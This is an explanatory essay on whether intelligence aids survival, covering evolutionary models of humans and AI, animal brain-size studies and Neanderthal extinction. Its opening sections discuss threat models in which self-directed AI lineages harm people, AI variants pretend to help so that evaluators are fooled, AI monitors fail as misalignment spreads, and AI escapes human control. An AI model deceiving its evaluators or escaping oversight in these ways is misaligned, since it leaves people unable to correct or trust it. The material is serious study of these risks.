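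If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, careful people give something up and gain nothing extra, so their share of the population falls towards zero. They can persist if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but usually only when they are already numerous, because AI systems help little when few people are careful, and there is then little benefit to keep.

The model treats carefulness as an inherited human trait that spreads through births, so selection acts on it slowly. If the effort of being careful reduced the growth of careful families by 2% per generation, their share of the population would take about 220 generations, or more than 5,000 years, to fall from 90% to 10%. The same process could be much faster among firms. A firm that paid for thorough checks on its AI systems might lose customers within months to a rival that relied on other firms' checks.

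### Whether enough help remains for humans to survive

Selection favours the amount of help that is best for AI growth, which may be too little for people. In the model, the human growth rate per generation is:

*g* + *E*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

Here *g* is the growth rate without AI, *b* is the benefit from aligned activity and *d* is the damage from self-directed activity. Exposure, *E*, rises with the number of AI instances per person.

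Suppose *g* is 0.1, *b* and *d* are both 0.5, and exposure can rise from 0 to 1. If 20% of instances help, the human population grows by about 4% per generation at an exposure of 0.2 but shrinks by about 18% per generation at an exposure of 1. At full exposure, at least 40% of instances would have to help to keep the human population from shrinking. Human population growth while AI systems are scarce would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

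For the human population to fall to zero, the AI population must also be able to outgrow it without human repairs, and self-directed AI must do serious damage. If *d* were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the human population would keep growing even if no AI system helped. *d* might be that low for an AI population that used only land and energy that people did not need.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameters with lineages that could not restore themselves. Selection favoured giving humans as much help as they needed in only 2.4% of them. When people also gave rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal offspring, the figure rose to 36.4%. Without rewards, it reached 99.7% when shocks were more frequent, people judged more accurately, helping was less of a disadvantage to instances and humans needed less help. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows the realistic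 range of any of the parameters. For example, there is no record of failures that would have wiped out a whole AI lineage if people had not restored it.

### Why dependent AI cannot drive humans to zero

Suppose now that AI lineages cannot restore themselves, and that people's capacity to restore them shrinks with the human population. If self-directed AI makes the human population fall, fewer AI instances recover from each shock. The AI population then shrinks and does less damage, so the human population starts to rise again.

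In one simulation of this case, selection held the share of help at 20%, but people needed 32%. Human numbers fell until the AI population collapsed. Human numbers then recovered, and the AI population began to grow again. The AIs' dependence on people therefore protected them, even though it did not produce enough help to sustain them.

The protection lasts only if shocks continue and human repairs become useless as the human population approaches zero. If a few surviving technicians could restore the whole AI population, the human population could keep declining. The model also limits how much damage AI can do in one generation, which rules out a single attack that kills everyone. Its population sizes are continuous, so a human population that never reaches zero in the model could still fall to a level at which real people would die out by chance. The result suggests that dependent AI tends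 to weaken as the human population shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee human survival.

AI lineages that can restore themselves well enough keep growing as the human population declines. The outcome can then depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which a larger human population had more capacity for restoration and so drew more help from AI. In 52% of the runs, this help reached the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population could only grow. One of these runs had five shocks in the first human generation. In a run with only one shock in that time, humans died out because the AI population grew before people had built up enough capacity. Early AI failures can therefore benefit people in this model.

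### Dependence as bargaining power

Other models also link human prospects to mutual dependence. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) finds that, in a simplified version of its equations, strengthening the reciprocal ties between people and AI never leaves either worse off. But that result takes the strength of the ties as given, so it does not show whether AI lineages that gave less in return would spread.

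Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two populations that bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If an AI with no concern for people would lose 30% of its output without them, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep people around, so a deal that leaves both sides better off is possible. If it would lose only 10%, no such deal exists.

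Capability has no direct effect on this condition. An AI that becomes ten times as productive produces ten times as much both with and without people, so the fraction it would lose without them stays the same. In the model, greater capability harms people only through its consequences, such as making the AI more independent or better able to withstand human retaliation. Mohseni assumes these consequences rather than deriving them.

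People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with strong bargaining power would pay them only enough to keep them working. Rival suppliers of the same input would also undercut one another, so if several countries could supply the same chips, none could charge much. A country that controlled the only supply could bargain for more, but it would not have to share its gains with anyone else.

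One objection is that an AI that does not need people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees if the AI wants nothing people have, but expects an AI with unlimited goals to compete for their land, energy and materials. Much the same assumption determines the size of *d* in Lo and Zhao's equation.

### Penalties and what happens when they end

People can also punish AI systems that do not help. In Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources spread faster, so punishment works only if the expected penalty for giving people nothing is larger than the share that an aligned variant gives them. If aligned variants give up 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of theirs, the expected penalty is 20%, which is enough. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as misalignment spreads among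 them. In this example, aligned variants spread more slowly than misaligned ones once more than half the population is misaligned.

Lo and Zhao show that severe penalties can favour pretence over honest help when evaluators make mistakes. Suppose genuinely helping people reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, and escaping human control reduces them by 20%. Suppose also that evaluators misjudge 10% of the instances that genuinely help and 10% of those that ignore people. If the penalty is less than about 12% of an instance's offspring, instances that ignore people leave the most offspring. If it is more than about 56%, pretenders do, because genuine helpers are sometimes penalised by mistake and pretenders never are. Selection favours honest help only between those limits. This result assumes that pretenders always fool evaluators. If evaluators sometimes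 caught them, they could use harsher penalties.

If people can no longer impose penalties, selection starts to favour whatever spreads best without penalties. For example, if people restore and reward instances at random, helping reduces fitness by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, then a fully aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed rival falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

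The change is slower when accurate restoration still favours some help. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of AI activity was still aligned on average during the first human generation after control ended, although the long-run aligned shares were 48%, 38% and 20%. The typical time to come close to those shares was 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, so decades of good behaviour after control ended would not show that the behaviour would last. Conditions probably would not stay fixed for that long, so the long-run shares are better treated as directions of change than as forecasts.

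### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

All these models treat humans and AI as separate populations, but some biologists think the two could merge. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) compares their growing interdependence with the origin of complex cells, which began when two kinds of microbe joined. In such a union, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025).

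The proposal builds on an earlier paper by Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, which includes an experiment with two strains of bacteria. The strains were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Researchers grew 60 mixed communities of the two strains in small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities with the most even mixture and used two samples from each to start the next 60. Even mixtures survived for 35 rounds because selection among whole communities overcame the green strain's faster growth within them. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the green strain took over every well.

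Rainey imagines a similar arrangement for people and AI, in which society requires everyone to carry an AI device and each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Person-device pairs that worked well together would leave more such pairs. Over time, selection would tie the reproduction of person and device more closely together, and society would no longer need to enforce the arrangement.

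If that happened, an AI could not gain by reducing the number of humans, because it could not reproduce without them. Humans would be better protected than in Lo and Zhao's model, where a lineage can become independent and keep growing while people decline. But this protection requires each AI to pass mainly from parents to children. Today a company can sell one model to millions of people, who can switch to another at any time, and the model's success does not depend on how many children they have. AI generations are also far shorter than human ones, so selection among AI systems could weaken the partnership much faster than selection among families could strengthen it.

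Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), published in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, sets out stricter conditions for a merger. The combination of human and AI must itself reproduce, and its offspring must inherit its traits, so interdependence alone is not enough. Present language models do not meet these conditions, because developers update them and they produce no joint offspring with their users. Such systems can change which people have more children, but that alone does not make human and AI a new individual.

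Rainey sees more potential in AI lineages that reproduce and form lasting partnerships with people, and in AI that children inherit. Businesses, which compete but do not ordinarily have offspring, might offer another way. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and create a similar firm. Competition might then favour the firms that copied themselves best, and those firms might keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions most closely.

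People might not be in charge after a merger. When two microbes merged to form the first complex cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created the AI. Hochberg is less worried, and points out that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life. Szathmáry, quoted by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, fears a different major transition, in which AI replaces or dominates people instead of merging with them.

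Mitochondria have been very successful in evolutionary terms, since nearly all complex cells contain them. People in a similar position might also be numerous while having little control over their lives. But even that security depends on remaining useful. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

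## Whether intelligence helps animal species survive

In mathematical models, intelligence can raise fitness, lower it or make no difference, depending on the assumptions about the environment. Animals provide evidence about which assumptions are realistic, because species differ widely in how well they learn and solve problems, and biologists can observe which ones spread and which die out.

In 1995, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations, and disagreed about the value of intelligence. The Planetary Society reprinted their exchange as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Sagan held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this. By his estimate, as many as 50 billion species have existed, and only one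 became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. He could think of only two explanations: natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

If intelligence is merely hard to evolve, it could still be a great advantage to any species that has it. In Mayr's own history of life, the first cell with a nucleus arose about 1.8 billion years ago through what he called a unique event, yet all animals, plants and fungi descend from it. How often a trait evolved is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to evolve than to how useful it is.

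The figure of 50 billion also exaggerates how many chances intelligence had to evolve. Many of those species had no nervous system, so no small change could have brought them close to intelligence, and related species inherited the same obstacles from their ancestors. Sagan added that a capable species may eliminate rivals that would otherwise have caught up. If so, high intelligence might be rare partly because it gives a species such a large advantage over its rivals.

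Sagan also accused Mayr of using the example of Earth selectively. He argued that if we can generalise from one planet, then planets with life tend to produce intelligence, since Earth did so with some 5 billion years still to go, and that if we cannot, Mayr's argument fails too. But generalising from Earth to other planets with life is flawed here, because only intelligent beings can have this debate, and they would find intelligence on their own planet however rare it was elsewhere.

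Mayr accepted that ravens, parrots, porpoises, apes and some other animals have a degree of intelligence. Such distantly related groups probably would not all have acquired and kept it if it were useless. How hard intelligence is to evolve hardly matters for AI, because engineers supply the capability. The relevant evidence is about whether intelligence helps the species that already have it.

### Introduced species and variable climates

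Releasing animals outside their native range is a rough test of how a species copes with unfamiliar food, predators and weather. Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 releases of birds in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005) and more than 400 releases of mammals in *Brain size predicts the success of mammal species introduced into novel environments* (2008). In both groups, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Among mammals, this remained true after the researchers accounted for the effort people had put into each introduction and the range of habitats a species used.

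*Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles, found the same pattern in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. The paper suggests that food may be scarcer there, which would make a large brain harder to sustain.

*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that brain size affected the success of parrot species that people brought to the United States. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one about a third of the time. Only the time since a species first arrived clearly predicted success. But parrots generally have large brains, so comparing only parrots could miss an effect that would be visible between parrots and pigeons.

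All these studies use brain size as a proxy for intelligence. Since bigger animals have bigger brains, researchers measure how far a species' brain size is above or below what is typical for its body mass. A species can therefore score higher just because its body shrank. Brain size may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) found no sign that larger-brained octopuses, squid and their relatives had more ways of hunting or defending themselves, although much of the behavioural data was missing.

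Related species are not independent evidence. If twenty large-brained parrot species inherited their brain size from one ancestor, and twenty small-brained pigeon species inherited theirs from another, they provide closer to two data points than forty. Parrots and pigeons also differ in diet, lifespan and other traits, any of which might explain why one group survived better. Statistical methods that use the family tree reduce this problem but cannot remove it when only a few branches differ.

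*Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared more than 1,200 species and found that birds in more variable climates tend to have larger brains relative to body size. Either variable climates favour larger brains, or birds that already have large brains can move into places where others would fail.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero found in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (2017) that large-brained species had steadier populations when conditions changed. According to a press release in Birding Wire, such species often had their large brains before they colonised variable environments. Steadiness matters because, as in Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that avoids very bad years can outgrow one with a higher average. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, a survey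 of 220 bird species, also found lower adult mortality in species with larger brains.

Animals can also survive hard winters without high intelligence. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse live in cold, unpredictable places all year without large brains. In winter, many of them live on buds or conifer needles, which are plentiful but hard to digest, so they have less need to work out where else to find food.

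### Extinct and endangered mammals

Many large mammals died out during the last ice age and the millennia after it, as the climate changed and people spread across the world. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 of these species with 291 living ones. Brains do not fossilise, so the researchers used the volume of the space inside the skull. The size of the difference depended heavily on how they treated relatedness:

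| Method of comparison | How much larger the survivors' brains were, for their body size |
|---|---|
| All species together | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates | 53% |
| Using the full family tree | 14% |

Most of the raw difference is therefore between whole branches of the mammal family tree. Giant ground sloths and the giant relatives of armadillos and wombats had small brains, and almost all the large species in those groups went extinct. They also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. It is hard to tell how much of their extinction was due to their small brains and how much to where they lived.

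Body mass was the best predictor of extinction, accounting for 81% of the variation on its own. Adding brain size raised this to 84%, a small but statistically clear improvement. Dembitzer and colleagues also found that brain size had not evolved at a different rate in the survivors, which suggests that their larger brains were an advantage they already had and not a response to the crisis.

Among mammals alive today, more intelligent species appear less likely to survive. Eric Abelson's *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016) found that species with relatively large brains are at greater risk of extinction, especially if their bodies are small. Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* cautions that cause and effect are unclear.

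Larger brains probably raise extinction risk in mammals indirectly, by slowing reproduction. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues, 2016) used data on 474 species to separate any direct effect of brain size on extinction risk from effects through other traits. Species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and these traits raised the risk. The study found no direct effect across the whole sample, but it did find a direct increase in risk among primates. Gonzalez-Suarez told Inside Science that energy an animal spends on its brain is not available for reproduction.

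Slow reproduction is dangerous for a species. Suppose 95% of the adults of a clever, slow-breeding species survive each year, and every 100 adults produce six young that reach adulthood. The population grows by 1% a year. In a fast-breeding species, 60% of adults survive and every 100 produce 45 young that reach adulthood, so the population grows by 5%. If hunters then kill five more of every 100 adults in both species each year, the fast-breeding population stops growing, while the slow-breeding one shrinks by 4% a year and falls to 13% of its original size after 50 years. To prevent this decline, the clever species would have to avoid four-fifths of the extra deaths.

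Large brains could help species survive in one period and harm them in another, perhaps because the dangers differ. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that Abelson later studied 40 million years of extinctions among carnivores. For most species, such as one the size of a weasel, doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, but it made little difference for the largest tenth. When dangers are occasional, a flexible animal can avoid some of them, and its population has time to recover from the rest. Hunting and deforestation continue year after year, which leaves slow breeders no time to recover.

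The studies also measure different outcomes. Some look at species that are already extinct, and others at whether living species are listed as endangered, which is a judgement about the future. The comparisons among living mammals leave out the many small-brained giants that died out in the ice-age extinctions.

### Breeding for learning and for larger brains

Experiments can show whether intelligence itself has drawbacks, because researchers decide which animals breed. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave flies two foods to lay eggs on, one containing bitter quinine. Hours later they offered the same foods without quinine, and favoured the offspring of flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. After about 15 generations, the flies were markedly better at this task.

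Mery and Kawecki reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) that larvae from fly populations selected for learning ability competed less well for food than larvae from unselected populations. The larvae had nothing to learn in that contest, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than using it. Burger, Kolß and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies selected for learning lived 15% shorter lives on average. They also found that young flies from populations other researchers had selected for long life learned almost 40% less well than normal.

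The disadvantages of faster learning vary between species. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that became fast learners within 10 generations of selection and showed only modest disadvantages. Their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps, which is further evidence that animals can differ in ability without differing in brain size.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains. They let pairs of fish breed, measured the parents' brains after death, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains relative to body size. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained lines. *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013) reported that large-brained females did better on a test of number learning. But the large-brained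 lines had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, then tested whether the larger brains helped fish survive. They put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. Brain size made no difference to survival during the first six weeks, when the streams had no predator. They then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream.

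| Guppies | Survived 13 weeks with the predator |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

Large-brained females had a clear advantage, but males had none. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males lost any benefit because they are also more colourful, which makes them easier for predators to see.

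For females, the survival benefit of a larger brain and the reduction in brood size nearly cancel out. If the danger stayed constant, the survival figures imply that a large-brained female could expect to live about 20% longer after the predator arrived. If every one of her broods were 19% smaller, she would leave about 2% fewer young over that time. A larger brain would probably help her leave more young in a more dangerous stream, but she would leave fewer in a safe one. This is only a rough calculation, because the survival and brood-size figures come from separate experiments and only first broods were 19% smaller.

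### Differences among individuals in the wild

Natural selection acts on differences between individuals, so the most direct evidence comes from testing wild animals' cognition and tracking their survival and reproduction. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between test performance and some measure of survival or reproduction. They found no statistically significant link in 149 cases (71%). Animals that performed better on the tests had higher survival or reproduction in 48 cases and lower in 14.

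If cognition had no effect, chance would produce about five significant results in each direction. Both counts are well above that, but they are probably inflated. Journals have been more willing to publish significant results, none of the studies' plans were registered in advance, and larger studies were less likely to find an effect. About 70% of the significant relationships were restricted in some way, such as applying to only one sex. Madden and colleagues had planned to combine the effects in a meta-analysis, but decided the data would not support robust conclusions and counted results instead.

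One of the reversed results comes from *The quick are the dead* (2018), in which Madden and colleagues tested young pheasants in captivity and then released them into the wild. The birds that were slow to abandon a rule after it stopped working survived longer. Dropping a rule soon after it fails is a mistake if the rule usually turns out to be right.

A lack of significant results does not show that intelligence has no effect. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a review of such research, notes that most studies last only two or three years and may miss rare events in which intelligence matters most. Many are also small. If 55% of fast learners survived to breed, compared with 50% of slow learners, a researcher would need about 3,000 animals to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Yet if fast learning were fully inherited and had no other effect, it would spread from 1% of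 the population to half in about 48 generations.

The results also depend on which abilities researchers measure. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, gave several tests to 143 wild mice. Mice that were better at solving problems and restraining impulses lived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival. In the wider review, though, broad abilities such as problem-solving were more likely than narrow ones to correlate with fitness. An AI system's overall score could similarly fail to reflect the one skill that determines whether it spreads.

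### What biomass and persistence can show

If intelligence were a great advantage, one might expect intelligent species to dominate the living world. By weight, they don't. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the total for each group in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018):

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
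| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 times |
| Fungi | 12 | 200 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about a ninth |

Whether plants rank above bacteria by biomass depends on whether non-living wood is counted. According to *The Woody Planet*, tree trunks and stems make up 70% of plant biomass. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood. On that assumption, plants contain 45 billion tonnes of living carbon, less than bacteria do.

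Even a perfect count would be a poor way to compare the fitness of species that live so differently. Plants get their energy from sunlight, while animals eat plants or each other and turn only a small part of their food into new tissue. So lions are bound to be scarcer than the animals they eat, but this does not mean that zebras are outcompeting them. Both populations can stay the same size for thousands of years, each with a fitness of one.

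A population's size is a poor guide to whether it is growing. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. A count is most informative when it is repeated over time and covers populations that need the same resources. For AI, that would mean comparing counts of models that do the same work on the same kind of chips.

Livestock are a special case because people decide how many there are. They outweigh all wild mammals about fourteen to one. Dembitzer and colleagues note that domestic animals probably have smaller brains than their wild relatives. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, while more than a billion cattle, its less capable descendants, now live under human care. A cheap, obedient AI model could likewise outnumber a more capable one if its owners had little use for the extra capability.

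Comparisons of persistence have a similar problem when they compare a vast group of microbes with one species. Fossils that look like modern cyanobacteria are almost 3.5 billion years old, whereas *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. But early microbes are our ancestors too, as Sagan reminded Mayr. Every living lineage goes back equally far, so a fair comparison would be of how long individual species of each kind tend to last. The number of extinct species in our own genus is relevant, but their extinction has several possible causes.

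### Which costs carry over to AI

The disadvantages of intelligence in animals come from running a brain and from growing one inside a body that also has to reproduce. AI systems share the first kind of disadvantage more than the second.

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. More capable AI models likewise tend to need more chips and electricity, so the same hardware runs fewer copies. The guppies faced a similar trade-off between brain tissue and offspring. AI operators, however, can send easy tasks to a small model and save the large one for hard tasks. Mery and Kawecki's flies had no such option and were at a disadvantage even when there was nothing to learn. An idle AI model costs almost nothing if it is stored as a file, but it occupies expensive memory if it must be ready to answer at once.

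A developer pays to train a model once, and every copy benefits. Animals have no close equivalent, since each young ape has to grow its own brain and learn for itself. A training run that costs $1 billion adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy if there are a million copies, but $10 million if there are only a hundred. This favours models that many people already want, and makes it hard for a capable model to survive in a small niche. But if the world changes so much that a model becomes useless, the developer may have to pay for training again.

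Large brains endanger living mammals mainly because they come with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. These do not apply to AI, because a computer can copy a finished model in minutes or hours, however capable it is. They therefore give no reason to expect that greater capability would endanger AI. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues did not find that large brains protected mammals once they had separated out the effects of slow reproduction, so their results do not show that intelligence is an advantage either.

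The benefits may carry over better to AI systems, which also meet unfamiliar situations where flexible behaviour could help. But the animal evidence covers a narrow range of ability. A 9% difference in guppy brain size is weak evidence about a system that can write software or design its own successor. The animals in these studies also didn't depend on another species to make their bodies.

Limited hardware could still make AI systems slow to reproduce. Copies can multiply quickly while there are spare chips, but once every chip is in use, the number of running copies can grow only as fast as factories make more chips or engineers reduce the computing power each copy needs. If a disaster destroyed many data centres, replacing them could take years, and the delay would be as long for the most capable model as for any other that needed the same chips.

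## What human prehistory shows about more capable species replacing others

The animals in these studies differ only modestly in ability, so people who expect AI systems to displace humans often point to our own species instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans evolved much larger brains, and the future of gorillas now depends on what people decide. According to Edoardo Campanella's article in the Taipei Times, Russell fears people could lose their supremacy and autonomy in the same way once AI passes a threshold that nobody can locate in advance.

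Gorillas lost control of their future without going extinct. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where rangers and vets look after them, mountain gorillas increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. Grauer's gorillas, which live further west, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000 two decades later, after war brought hunters and miners into their forests. The two kinds of gorilla are presumably about equally intelligent, but the people around them behaved differently. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a more capable species can decide another's fate than of what it will decide. Gorillas also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people design AI systems and choose which ones to copy.

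Human dominance also depends on more than individual intelligence. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies and died in a part of central Australia where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were intelligent but lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations. AI systems start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge because developers train them on human writing.

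### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

The fate of the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, is the closest thing to a test of the gorilla problem. They lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago, and overlapped with modern humans in Europe for the last few thousand of those years.

In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which Neanderthals and modern humans could be equally intelligent but differ in culture, such as the number and quality of their tools. Larger populations produce more innovations, and better tools allow the land to support more people. A small population with better culture could therefore displace a larger one. Cosmos' *Did a lack of culture kill off the Neanderthals* reports that this feedback reduced the number of modern humans needed to displace the Neanderthals. Feldman told Stanford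 Bio-X that modern humans did not necessarily need a mutation that changed their brains to do this.

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, developed a version with an explicit threshold. The number of Neanderthals in a region, *N*, changes at the rate:

*rN*[1 − (*N* + *bH*)/*M*]

Here *r* is the Neanderthals' growth rate when they have plenty of room, *H* is the number of modern humans, and *M* is the number of Neanderthals the region could support without modern humans. The overlap *b* is how much one modern human reduces the Neanderthals' resources, compared with one more Neanderthal. A matching equation applies to modern humans. Each species' *M* jumps to a higher level once its population has enough skilled members.

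Suppose a region supports 100 individuals of either species at the low level of culture and 300 at the high level. The high level requires 75 skilled members, and half of any population learns the skills. An isolated population of 100 has 50 skilled members and stays at the low level, while one of 300 has 150 and stays at the high level. Two equally intelligent populations can therefore have very different sizes because of their histories. If modern humans are at the high level and Neanderthals at the low one, the long-run numbers depend on how far their needs overlap:

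| Overlap (*b*) | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 293 |
| 0.2 | 42 | 292 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 297 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 300 |

In the model, Neanderthals disappear once the overlap between the two species exceeds a third. But if both species reached the high level, each would settle at a population of 200 even with an overlap of a half. Neanderthals could have survived by learning from modern humans, but the model leaves out this possibility.

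Archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans had better culture than the Neanderthals they replaced. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) questions the habit of attributing the Neanderthals' disappearance to modern human "superiority". *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) reports that the two species left indistinguishable tools in the eastern Mediterranean in the period before the replacement.

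In Kolodny and Feldman's model, neither modern humans nor Neanderthals have a selective advantage. At each step, one band of hunter-gatherers dies out at random and a copy of another band, of either species, takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa gets a chance to settle in Europe. In the main version, no Neanderthals move the other way, so modern humans can return to Europe after dying out there, but Neanderthals cannot. Modern humans are therefore certain to take over eventually, even if migration is rare.

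If bands of both species migrate at the same rate, the odds favour the larger population by roughly the square of the ratio of their sizes. An African population twice as large as the European one would replace it about four times out of five. The timing is also plausible, since with 100 bands of 50 people in Europe, the model is consistent with 12,000 years of coexistence provided territories changed hands at least about once in 500 years. Kolodny and Feldman add that in such small populations, chance could have outweighed a real advantage of 0.01%, or perhaps even 1% where only small groups met.

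The model does not explain why Africa had more people or why migrants went mainly one way, and better skills could have caused both. It also fixes the number of territories, so it cannot explain why population density rose twofold to tenfold in many places around the time of the replacement and over the following millennia. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that contact between the species, together with new surroundings, produced a burst of innovation, which would make better culture a result of the expansion rather than its cause. Even then, modern humans' absolute fitness must have risen for their numbers to grow, and chance replacement alone does not predict that rise.

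Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, left modern humans out altogether. They simulated Neanderthal populations for 10,000 years, using birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone threatened only populations that started with about 50 members. Allee effects, the problems that sparse populations have in finding mates and cooperating, were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of females who give birth each year is:

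33% × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

Here *N* is the population size and *A* is the strength of the Allee effect. For a population of 1,000, an *A* of 301 lowers the share from 33% to about 25%, so the average interval between births rises from three years to four. With that *A*, every simulated population that started at 1,000 died out.

Four years between births is well within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years among recent hunter-gatherers. But a group with long intervals between births can persist if fewer of its members die young. Nobody knows how strongly low density reduced Neanderthal births. *Living on the edge* (2019) finds that Neanderthal populations were similarly sensitive to deaths, since a drop of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children would have caused extinction in under 2,000 years. Populations this fragile could have died out without competition, but a slight competitive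 disadvantage would also have been enough.

Neanderthals lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, which is puzzling if their small numbers were so dangerous. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a long enough run of bad luck happens eventually, and that modern humans may have hastened their extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) also suggests that fragmentation contributed, because Neanderthal numbers fell while the area of suitable territory did not.

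Neanderthals might instead have merged with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that small but repeated immigration from a much larger modern human population could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither species had an advantage. In a simpler calculation, if newcomers replaced 1% of the gene pool every 25 years, Neanderthal ancestry would fall to 2% in about 9,700 years. However, gradual absorption should have left some recent modern human ancestry in late Neanderthals, and DNA from five of them, published in 2018, showed none.

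*What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that most Neanderthals who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from one lineage and had very similar DNA. But *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (Choi, 2026) describes unexpected diversity in north-western Europe. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes a study of 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France that found almost no mating between close relatives. These results may be compatible, since regions may have differed and a population can have little diversity overall without close relatives mating. But they make inbreeding less convincing as a general explanation of their extinction.

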